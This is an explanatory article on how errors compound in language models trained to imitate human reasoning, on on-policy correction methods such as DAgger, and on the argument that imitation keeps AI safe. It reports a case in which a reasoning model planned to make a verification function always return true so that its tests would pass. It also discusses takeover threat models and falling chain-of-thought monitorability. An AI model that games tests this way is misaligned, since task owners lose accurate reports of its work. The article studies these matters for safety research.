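# Correcting an imitator's reasoning errors by on-policy training while keeping its reasoning humanlike

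## How a copied chain of thought goes astray, and why anyone wants it to stay humanlike

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (It actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Developers train one by running a neural network over a very large body of text, in the simplest case text that people wrote, and adjusting the network's internal numbers so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. They generate new text by picking a word according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the result, repeatedly.

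A model of this kind is an imitator because it predicts what a person would write next. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-word training is a special case of behavior cloning. In behavior cloning, the most basic method in imitation learning, a machine learns a skill by copying an expert's recorded choices. Human text includes people working through problems, so the imitator learns to produce that too. The text it writes on the way to an answer is its chain of thought.

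### One slip and what follows from it

Take a school problem. A hall has 12 rows of 17 seats, 36 seats are out of use, and 8 classes share the rest equally at 6 dollars a seat. What does each class pay? The solution runs 12 × 17 = 204, then 204 − 36 = 168, then 168 ÷ 8 = 21, then 21 × 6 = 126 dollars. An imitator with thousands of such solutions in its training data will usually write exactly this. But suppose that this time it drops a ten in the first line:

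- 12 × 17 = 194. This is the slip.
- 194 − 36 = 158. The subtraction is correct, but it starts from a wrong number, because 194 now stands in the text like any other given.
- 158 ÷ 8 = 19.75. Also correct, except that seats don't come in quarters.
- "So each class gets 20 seats and pays 120 dollars." This is a new mistake. Eight classes with 20 seats each need 160, and by the model's own count there are 158.

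The prefix is everything already written when the model chooses its next word. By the third line, the prefix is probably one that no human example contains. Textbook authors pick numbers that come out whole, and people who publish solutions delete their false starts. A pupil who arrived at 19.75 seats might well stop, suspect the multiplication and redo it, but on scrap paper, which mostly doesn't end up in training data. So the imitator has the least to go on where it most needs an example. Its data instead contain many solutions that continue confidently to the last line.

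Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias. During training the model sees only prefixes that people wrote, but in use it sees prefixes that it wrote itself. Its errors therefore compound, with each mistake making the next more likely. Imitation learning has the same problem outside language. A car that has learned to steer from recordings of good drivers drifts a little toward the verge, reaches a position that good drivers never get into, and drifts further. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes the problem in copied reasoning, where one early error carries every later prefix outside the teacher's data and the worst-case gap grows as the square of the number of steps.

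Rohatgi and colleagues stress that next-word training on enough data need not amplify errors at all, however long the text, if the model can represent the human distribution exactly (the probabilities with which people would produce each possible continuation). Errors amplify when the model is too limited to represent what it copies. In practice, a finite network that copies everything people write is surely too limited.

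### Do real models do this?

They do, though the cleanest experiments measure something slightly different from a slip inside a single chain of thought.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. So missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. The models had already given an answer, and the most likely text to follow an answer is a justification of it.

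*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task almost as simple as the hall problem. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. It was then given one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate would explain part of this, since at 99% accuracy per step, half of all runs contain an error by about step 69. But the error rate also rose as the task went on. Old errors carried forward couldn't explain the rise, because a correct addition to a wrong total was scored as correct.

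To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the conversation history at rates they chose. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models did much better than smaller ones when a long history was free of errors, but no better when it contained them. The effect seems to require steps that are hard enough to get wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a counter that only ever went up by one, and their count stayed correct.

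The exception was versions of Qwen3 that developers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. These did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This doesn't establish that the training teaches a model to recover from its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues offer two other explanations, which their experiment doesn't separate. The training may weaken the habit of continuing a text in the manner it began. Or the models may avoid self-conditioning because their earlier reasoning is removed from the history and they work out each turn afresh; their reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. Starting afresh would help much less inside one chain of thought, where each line has to build on earlier ones.

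Researchers also disagree somewhat about what causes errors to snowball. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tested snowballing on models' own responses, with the models' weights frozen, and describes self-conditioning as a property of decoding (the word-by-word writing), not of training. The errors do seem to build up during decoding, but training may still help because it determines how heavily a model relies on its own earlier text.

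### Why training on the model's own text helps

Off-policy training uses text that someone else produced. All the next-word training above is off-policy because people wrote the prefixes. On-policy training uses text that the model being trained produced. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the rule that picks the next action, here the next word.) The advantage of on-policy training is that if the model tends to write 194 and end up at 19.75 seats, it will do so during training, when a person or a program can respond to that prefix.

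The training target has to be a response to the prefix the model actually wrote. One early method fed the model some of its own words but kept the original human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show the problem this causes. Suppose the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth human word is "walk", so the method trains the model to write "walk" again.

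One fix is to have a teacher, either a person or a stronger model, look at the actual prefix and supply a sensible continuation ("that isn't a whole number, so recheck the multiplication"). The other is to use an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. In its simplest form, the developers sample many attempts at a problem, raise the probability of every word in the attempts that ended correctly, and lower it for the others. Among a hundred attempts at the hall problem, a few might reach 19.75, go back, find the missing ten and finish with 126 dollars. Rewarding those attempts makes the model more likely to go back at just the prefixes where it's useful, without a human having to write an example.

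Ranzato and colleagues trained models this way in 2015 for translation, summarization and image captioning, scoring each finished text by its overlap with a human reference. They also explain why such training doesn't start from scratch. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words and sentences of ten to thirty words, a model that starts out choosing words at random will essentially never produce anything worth rewarding. So they started with an imitator and let it move away from imitation only gradually.

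On-policy training only covers the prefixes that come up in training, so rewarding right answers from error-free starting points doesn't necessarily teach a model to recover from errors already in its context. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the conversation before asking a question, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance of three leading models fell by 38% on a set of spatial mathematics problems and by 40% on coding. The researchers then trained small models with an ordinary outcome reward, but this did not fix the weakness. When they also planted synthetic errors in the training conversations, the models did 43–60% better in bad contexts than those with the ordinary training.

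The drawback of grading only the answer is that the wording of the reasoning doesn't directly affect the grade. Full English sentences that end in 126 get the reward, but so does the string "204 168 21 126", as would a page of private abbreviations with the same ending. The reward therefore doesn't favor a human style over another that works equally well. If an odd style works slightly better, training will strengthen it, just as it strengthened rechecking.

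The words *may* change for that reason, but there's a decent argument that they often won't. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, argues that a model trained on human text will find human language the most useful medium for getting to right answers, in which case outcome reward reinforces human language. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. Training on-policy is also a separate choice from using outcome reward, because who writes the prefix doesn't determine what signal comes back. A developer can train on-policy and have a human, or a model of a human, supply the signal at every step.

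### The case for imitation safety

Even when the answers are right, people care if the wording of the reasoning changes, partly because they want to read it and partly because of a hope about safety that dates from well before chains of thought became important.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts with a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." It won't plot to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place, and the argument for this is simple and doesn't depend on how the system works internally. Michael Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* turned this idea into a proposal to put a group of willing people in a house with a computer, record what they type in response to what they see, train a model to predict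 it, and then run many fast copies of the model.

Cohen and Marcus Hutter gave the fullest defense in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a 2025 article for *AI Magazine*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be easy to tell from a human, which is exactly what its training discourages. They contrast this with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they regard as a real extinction risk because training makes them as competent as possible instead of as humanlike as possible.

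Most of the article answers six objections, several of which involve something inside the imitator that has its own goals and takes over. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argues that because people plan, a good model of people must contain something like a planner. He worries that this planner will be slightly wrong, for instance because it lacks the limits on how far ahead a human looks. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world is clever enough to notice that the people in its data never plan like that. A commenter on Cohen's post suggests a gap in this reply. A neural network might learn to plan all at once and learn the human restrictions only later, and it could be dangerous in between. The reply does seem stronger for a finished, accurate imitator than for a half-trained one.

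Even if the argument holds, a faithful copy of people might do harm, because people lie, steal and start wars. Cohen and Hutter set out to exclude only extinction. Commenters on Cohen's post added that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and a thousand fast copies of a person would be in unusual circumstances from the start.

Christiano eventually rejects exact mimicry as a goal for an imperfect imitator, using the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks. The human stacks them in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over otherwise. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the human does. By many natural measures, its best imitation is to fail every time, because the human never stacks the blocks slowly, even though everyone would prefer a slow success. The problem carries over fairly directly to reasoning. A model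 that makes more multiplication errors than a person may need to check its work more often than any person would, in which case its best chain of thought would be one that no human writes.

A third problem arises in unfamiliar situations. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an imitator in a novel setting has to keep some probability on actions the human would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. Reward training can then find those actions and amplify them. The prefix with 19.75 seats is a slightly novel setting, so the imitator's humanlike habits constrain it least where it most needs correction.

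Finally, a series of humanlike steps can lead somewhere no human has been. A proof can use only moves that any mathematician would make and still arrive at a theorem nobody had thought of, and a plan can do the same. Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, raises this as an objection to Christiano's idea of building a powerful system from many small, safe pieces of humanlike thinking. He compares such a system to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following written rules. The person doesn't control what the replies say. Likewise, he argues, a large aggregate that understands things its parts don't won't inherit the parts' good intentions. Christiano answers that bad aims come from specific optimization pressures, and that the task is to put the pieces together without adding any. If he is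 right, a long chain of human steps is dangerous mainly to the extent that something selected the chain for where it ended up, as outcome reward does.

### Four meanings of "humanlike"

The two lines of defense above don't ask for quite the same thing. Cohen and Hutter want behavior that is hard to distinguish from a person's. Writing about agents built from language models, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, finds safety in individual steps "that a human would rate highly", joined in ways that people can understand. People often run at least four properties together here:

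- Text can be probable under the human distribution, meaning that a person in that situation might well have written it.
- It can be legible, meaning that a person can follow it.
- It can be faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer.
- Its steps can be ones that a person would endorse, on a careful reading, as a good way to proceed.

A case from Baker and colleagues shows that legible, fairly humanlike reasoning can still be unacceptable. During training, an OpenAI reasoning model had to repair some code so that its tests would pass. It wrote in its chain of thought that a real solution would be hard, that the tests only checked a certain function, and that it could "fudge" the matter by making the verification function always return true. Anyone can follow this reasoning, and it seems faithful at least on the main point, since the model then did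 what it had written. It's also not very improbable as human text, since many programmers have had the same thought. But whoever set the task would not endorse the plan, even though a monitor could catch it by reading the text.

The slip in the hall problem also shows that what people are likely to write can differ from what they would endorse. People sometimes write 12 × 17 = 194, so a perfect imitator would too, as often as they do. Removing that error moves the model away from the human distribution, in a direction nobody objects to. A person could follow and easily endorse ten thousand consecutive steps without a mistake, but would be extremely unlikely to produce them.

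Legibility also does not guarantee monitorability, which is a reader's ability to detect what a model is doing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats readable language and faithfulness as separate conditions for monitorability, and reports on recent models support this distinction. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative, but harder to monitor than that of past models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

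We therefore want a training scheme to produce both reliable long reasoning and imitation safety. Reliable long reasoning seems to require training on the states the model itself reaches. Imitation safety depends on the model continuing to reason as people do in those same states, where there are few human examples. Matching the human distribution exactly would also preserve human slips, so a successful scheme has to make the model go wrong less often while keeping the rest of its reasoning something a person could have written, or at least could follow and approve.

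## Training on human text alone: how fast the errors grow

On-policy training takes more work than copying human text, because a person or a program has to respond to the texts that the model writes. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how large an imitator's errors become without it. Theorists' answers range from error that grows with the square of the text's length to error that doesn't grow with length at all, and each answer is correct under its own assumptions.

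### The quadratic bound

The usual worst-case bound comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), a study of programs that learned to play a racing game and a Mario game by copying a better player. If an imitator chooses differently from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, and each of the task's T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then the imitator's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

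At any given step, the chance that the imitator leaves the expert's path for the first time is, on average, at most ε. In the worst case, every remaining step then goes wrong, and there are at most T of those. Each of the T steps therefore adds at most ε × T to the expected cost, for a total of at most T²ε. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the same imitator would get only Tε steps wrong on average. The extra factor of T is there because ε measures the imitator's errors only in the situations the expert encounters, not in those the imitator reaches after a mistake.

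On some tasks, errors do grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, at least at first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for one such case, which it credits to Kääriäinen. The formula fits, for instance, the task of recording whether a running count is odd or even. If the imitator gets each update wrong 1% of the time, one slip makes all the later entries wrong until a second slip cancels it. This gives an average of 0.52 wrong entries over 10 steps and 1.86 over 20, so doubling the length multiplies the errors by almost four. The growth later slows, and at 100 steps about 29 entries are wrong, whereas the bound T²ε would allow all 100.

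Ross and colleagues also give a bound for fixable mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound is then uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length T as long as u stays small. In the hall problem u is small, since a person handed the page with 19.75 seats on it would need only a minute to recheck the multiplication. But here ε has to be the imitator's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. Copying alone doesn't control that rate, though their on-policy method, dataset aggregation, does. So the imitator has to have learned to fix its mistakes, even if the expert could fix them easily.

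### One slip in a hundred

In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun presented a simpler argument that reached many more people, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of error at each reasoning step, the chance that 100 steps are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000.

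Sinha and colleagues note that this formula assumes the slip rate is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. They also point out that, under the formula, small gains in accuracy per step help a lot. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% moves the point at which half of all runs contain an error from step 69 to step 693, so an improvement that barely shows on a short test makes the model's error-free runs ten times as long.

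The second assumption matters much more than the first. Suppose that at each step the model is either on the path, meaning that everything it relies on is right, or off it. On the path, it makes an error with probability 1% per step. Off the path, it corrects the error and returns with probability 10% per step. In the long run departures and returns balance, so the fraction of steps spent off the path is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. The share of runs off the path gets close to that level within about 20 steps and stays there, however long the text. Only 37% of 100-step runs are free of errors, as before, but in 91% of runs the model is on the path at the end, when it gives its answer.

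| Chance of recovery per step (slip rate 1%) | On the path at step 100 | On the path at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

This calculation makes generous assumptions. It assumes that every slip can be repaired, that recovery is as likely fifty steps after a slip as one step after it, and that a repaired text is as good as one that never contained the slip.

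Real recovery rates suggest that this last assumption is wrong. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of AI agents operating websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 without help, often within a few steps, but on one set of Web tasks they recovered from only a third. If recovery had a constant 10% chance per step, nearly every error would be gone after 50 steps. The data look more like a mixture of errors that agents fix quickly and errors that they never fix, although some runs may have ended before the agent could recover. Suppose half of all slips are permanent. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, 61% of 100-step runs avoid a permanent error, but fewer than 1% of 1,000-step runs do. This is still LeCun's exponential decay, at half the rate. Agents also get feedback that a chain of thought lacks, because a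 website responds when they click on the wrong thing.

The assumption of independence also fails. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning, in which earlier slips make later ones more likely, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points to evidence that error rates go down at certain points in a text. It also cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If most tokens are easy, treating them all as equally likely to fail overstates the chance of error in long texts.

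### When the model can represent the expert

So far we have taken ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how good an imitator gets from a given number of examples, and whether long examples make it worse. They studied the log loss, which next-word training minimizes. The penalty at each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

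Their result uses Hellinger distance to measure how far apart two sources of text are, comparing the probabilities they give to whole texts. To compute the squared distance, we subtract the square root of one source's probability for a text from the square root of the other's, square the difference, and sum over all possible texts. The squared distance is 0 if the two sources are identical and 2 if they never produce the same text.

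Suppose the network can represent the expert exactly. After training on n complete examples, the squared distance between model and expert is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by n. The constant depends on the number of models the network can represent, but not on the length of the texts. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss in score is at most 4R times that squared distance, where R is the highest score a whole text can get.

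This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, which holds the error per step fixed while the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the text. Up to the first departure, the two have made identical choices and are in identical situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is writing. Examples written by the expert are therefore enough to control it. After a departure, the imitator can lose at most the whole score, R, however many steps remain. In effect, for a given number of examples, departures per step become rarer as texts get longer, which offsets the larger number of steps.

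Several conditions matter here:

- The score has to belong to the text as a whole, such as 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every step earns its own point, there's more to lose in a long text, and the bound grows accordingly.
- The model has to use the same parameters at every step. Language models do.
- People don't always write the same thing in the same situation. For an expert who varies, the guarantee is still independent of length, but it improves more slowly. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

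Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the model class, no on-policy imitation method can improve on this in general, even if the expert can show it what to do at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators trained with log loss did no worse on long runs than on short ones. The results with small language models were similar but less clear.

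If there were no further complications, copying would provide most of what people want from an imitator, including safety. The hope that imitation is safe can be stated mathematically: the probability that the model writes any kind of text that people never write can't exceed the squared Hellinger distance. Detailed plans to escape human control are one example, assuming for now that nobody writes them.

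The guarantee is much weaker in practice than the shape of the formula suggests, because the constant contains the logarithm of the number of models in the class. For a network with a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, a direct count puts that logarithm at around 11 billion, so the guarantee is uninformative until there are more than 11 billion complete examples. Networks learn from far fewer, so the direct count must be very pessimistic. Still, we can't use this theorem to calculate how close a real model is to its human sources.

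### When it can't

The bigger problem is the assumption that the model class contains the expert, which Rohatgi and colleagues drop. Even the best model that the network can represent then differs slightly from human text. They use C_apx to measure how much worse the trained model can be, given unlimited data. It is the ratio of the trained model's squared distance from human text to the best model's squared distance. A value of 1 means that training finds the best available model.

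For ordinary next-word training, C_apx can grow in proportion to the length of the text, and in the worst case it has no limit. If the best available model is at a squared distance of 0.0001 from human text, training on 1,000-token texts may return a model at a squared distance of about 0.1. At 10,000 tokens, the guarantee no longer rules out any model.

As a rough example, suppose one text in 10,000 uses a strange notation that the network can't represent. The best model ignores those texts and gets all the others right, which makes it almost perfect by Hellinger distance. But the log loss adds a penalty for each token, so one strange text can add several thousand penalties. Training may therefore produce a compromise that is a bit worse on everything. If a model gives zero probability to even one token that occurs, its penalty is infinite, which is how the unlimited cases arise.

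Rohatgi and colleagues fix the second problem by smoothing the probabilities and adding a new cross-validation step, which reduces C_apx to roughly the length of the text. The smoothing requires the probability that the expert gave to each token. An expert that is a language model can supply these probabilities, but nobody has them for human text.

They also prove that no repair of this kind can do much better. For any training target that is a sum of separate per-token penalties, C_apx grows at least in proportion to length in the worst case. The standard on-policy imitation methods use such targets, so moving from human prefixes to the model's own doesn't by itself prevent this growth, at least for the hardest problems.

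A different sort of method does get past it in principle. The ρ-estimator compares candidate models on whole texts, and picks the one that comes off best against its strongest rival. Its C_apx is a constant, whatever the length, so human examples do contain enough information to avoid the amplification. The trouble is the computation. Finding the best candidate against the strongest rival is a min-max problem, with one search inside another, and it's impractical for large models. (Adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to tell the model's output from the expert's, is a practical relative.)

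A cleverer algorithm probably can't be both fast and free of the growth. For a simple family of language models with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm achieves a C_apx that grows more slowly than every positive power of the length. With a vocabulary of two tokens, they can divide C_apx by any constant by using more computing time. Strictly speaking, the hardness proof does not rule out an intermediate rate, such as growth with the square root of the length.

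These are worst-case results, and human text isn't designed to be a worst case. But the amplification weakens the safety argument as much as it weakens reliability, because the same squared distance bounds how often the model produces text that people never write. One bad output in 10,000 might be tolerable where one in ten would not be.

### Two early measurements that disagreed

Before any of this theory about the log loss, two groups tried to measure exposure bias in ordinary prose and came to opposite conclusions.

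He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, trained a 16-layer transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 100 words of either the real continuation or one the model had written, and scored the next 20 words it wrote. The model did only 1% or 2% better after the real text, and this advantage didn't noticeably grow as the continuation got longer. If exposure bias were serious, the advantage should have been large and should have grown. Human raters gave the new text 3.61 out of 5 for quality after 60 real words and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own.

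The prefixes did significant damage only when they were much worse than the model's own. When He and colleagues replaced 30% of the words in a real prefix with random ones, the quality score fell by about 10%, and the model still drifted back toward normal prose as it continued. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it cancels most of the harm from exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, tested Ross and Bagnell's bound directly. They had the smallest GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a length of 512 tokens. At each token they compared its probabilities with those of an "oracle", a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. When GPT-2 sampled from its own probabilities, the total was 39% higher than if its error per token had never risen above its level on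 human prefixes. The total was 61% higher than that baseline when GPT-2 always took the most likely token, which tended to leave it repeating the same sentence.

The standard score for language models is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of human text. They also found that perplexity correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on human prefixes (0.9997), but only weakly with the accumulated error (0.40). This is expected, since perplexity isn't measured on prefixes that the model wrote.

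Length probably explains part of the disagreement. In the data of Arora and colleagues, the excess error builds up gradually, so much of it would not have appeared within 100 words. The oracle is also a weak point, because it too is a small model trained on human text, and its predictions of what should follow the fifth repetition of a sentence are not very reliable. And neither experiment involves the kind of mistake that matters for reasoning. If a model invents a squadron for an air marshal, the rest of the article can still be consistent with it, but an answer that builds on 194 is wrong.

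### Long chains of thought

Reasoning gives a clearer test, because the final answer shows whether the model recovered from an error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, cut the text off there and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The kind of error made little difference, and when the alteration was always a changed number, the rate still rose to 64.5% on difficult multi-step arithmetic.

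So whether errors snowball depends mostly on how hard the problem is for the model, and both sides of the older dispute may have been right about their own cases. These figures are likely to be optimistic, because Jia and Mu used only questions that the model could already solve, and a model makes most of its mistakes on questions it can't solve.

The small model rarely recovered by explicitly correcting the planted error. On the word problems it did so in only 1.6% of cases, and in 94.5% it carried on as if the error weren't there. In the hall problem, this would mean writing 12 × 17 = 194 and then 204 − 36 = 168. The answer is right, but a reader can't see where the 204 came from, and a careful person wouldn't write it that way. A model can evidently be good at recovering even when its text is a poor record of how it did so.

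When a model makes an error on a hard problem, it has to notice the error and then repair it, and it can fail at either step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examined 15,200 chains of thought from four open models. Noticing the error was the main bottleneck, but even when the researchers pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

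More examples seem to help, as Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that small models trained to copy 8,000 long chains of thought gave much longer answers, and most got markedly worse at simple arithmetic with a fixed number of steps. Their accuracy gradually recovered with more examples, and a model trained on 64,000 reasoned in a more disciplined way. The models apparently learned to write at length from a few thousand examples but needed more to learn to reason carefully.

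The best models now make errors so rarely that compounding shows only after many steps. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues had models add up long lists of numbers in one go, and measured the longest list each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. But GPT-5 learned to reason partly by reinforcement learning, so its result is not evidence of what imitation alone can achieve. Researchers rarely measure pure imitators now because almost nobody deploys them.

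### When copying may be enough

Copying is most likely to work when the network is large relative to what it copies and the examples are plentiful. It also helps if the examples show people catching their own mistakes, since only these teach an imitator what to do after an error like 19.75. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that copying worked efficiently when the training texts were close to what the model would have written, and was brittle when they were narrow or the training was too aggressive. A model learning school arithmetic from a large and varied set of human solutions probably meets these conditions, but a small model copying long proofs from a few thousand examples probably doesn't.

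Developers can find out which case they're in with a test from *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026). The researchers took a model's own wrong answers to 131 mathematics problems, cut each off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from every cut. The share of continuations that end correctly shows how well the model recovers, and how quickly that ability declines as more of the wrong answer is kept. If the model still recovers most of the time from late cuts, there's little for on-policy training to fix. If it recovers only from early ones, longer texts will mean more wrong answers, and lower perplexity on human text won't show whether the problem is fixed.

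## Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The most conservative way to train a model on its own mistakes is to let it write out its reasoning, show that to a person, and ask how they would continue. The person supplies every correct step, and no outcome reward pushes the model toward reasoning that works but no human would write.

### Dataset aggregation

Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, dataset aggregation, or DAgger for short. For written solutions like the one to the hall problem, it would go like this:

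1. People write solutions, and the imitator trains on them in the ordinary way.
2. The imitator attempts a new batch of problems.
3. An expert reads each attempt and, after every line, writes the line that they would have put next. After "12 × 17 = 194" that might be "no, 12 × 17 is 204". The imitator doesn't see this while it works. It carries on from 194, and the expert has to respond to the following line too, and the one after that.
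4. The developers add these new pairs of prefix and label to all the earlier ones, and train the imitator again on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new imitator, and finally keep whichever version does best on problems set aside for testing.

In step 2, the expert can also take some of the turns. A mixing parameter, β, sets the probability that the expert chooses the next step instead of the learner. It usually starts at 1, so the first round is all demonstrations, and then falls, for instance by half each round. Mixing helps because an early imitator makes so many mistakes that it reaches situations a better one would never reach, and labels for those situations are mostly wasted. But β has to fall, because the guarantee holds only if its average over the rounds approaches zero.

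In one of the original tests of DAgger, a human expert supplied the labels for a simple program that steered a kart around a race track floating in space. When the program trained only on the human's laps, it kept falling off, and more laps didn't help. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the human labeled one lap per round. After five rounds the program almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

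In another test, closer to text, a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue. It got 83.6% of letters right when it had trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when it had trained with DAgger on its own guesses. This needed no new labeling, because the right letter is the same whatever the program guessed before it. In a chain of thought, the right next line depends on the lines already written, so somebody has to read those lines to supply the next one.

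### Why the error grows only in proportion to length

The worst-case error of plain copying grows with the square of the text's length. A series of runs on a text of T steps helps show why DAgger does better. In the first run, the learner writes every step. In the second, the expert writes the last step, in the third the last two, and so on until the expert writes everything. Neighboring runs differ only in who writes one step, and the expert writes everything after that step in both.

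Suppose the learner chooses wrongly at such a step with average probability ε, and let u again be the most that one wrong choice can add to the loss. Each swap then adds at most uε on average, so T swaps add at most uTε. With 200 steps, an error rate of 1% and two wasted lines per mistake, this bound is four wasted lines. The quadratic bound is 400, which is more lines than the text contains.

Repeated retraining is meant to keep ε low in the learner's own situations. Each new version may fail in new ways, but every failure is labeled and added to the collection. Ross and colleagues prove that, averaged over enough rounds, the versions do nearly as well on their own situations as the best single policy could have done on everything collected, so at least one version must do that well. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to T, which is a lot for a long chain of thought,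 although the kart needed far fewer.

But "the best single policy" may not be very good. A network too small to learn both how to solve problems and how to fix solutions that have gone wrong will have a high ε no matter how many rounds it gets. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, also stresses that the bounds depend on the loss achievable in the situations visited, and adds that aggregation helps only when the corrections are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

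### Two tests on software agents

Two recent papers tested the idea on language-model agents that repair software. Both used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. An agent succeeds if its code change passes the project's tests. Papers in this area usually call the expert the "teacher" and the learner the "student".

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, let the student start each task, then had the teacher take over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and finish it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, then the teacher found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The researchers discarded runs whose fix failed the tests and trained the student only on the teacher's turns in the remaining runs.

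Compared with plain imitation of complete teacher runs, this improved the score by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student solved 39.0% of tasks after training on a mix of 961 corrected runs and 961 complete teacher runs, 4.6 percentage points more than after training on 2,000 complete teacher runs.

The larger student's best score was 40.0%. When Lauffer and colleagues trained it on its own opening turns as well as the teacher's continuation, it scored 31.8%, up from 31.2% before training, even though every training run ended in a working fix. The smaller student did equally well with or without its own turns. The benefit therefore seems to come from the teacher's response to the student's mistakes, and training the student to copy those mistakes too can cancel it. The researchers also found that the gap between the students'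 runs and the teacher's widened sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and kept growing, although these students had learned by copying that teacher.

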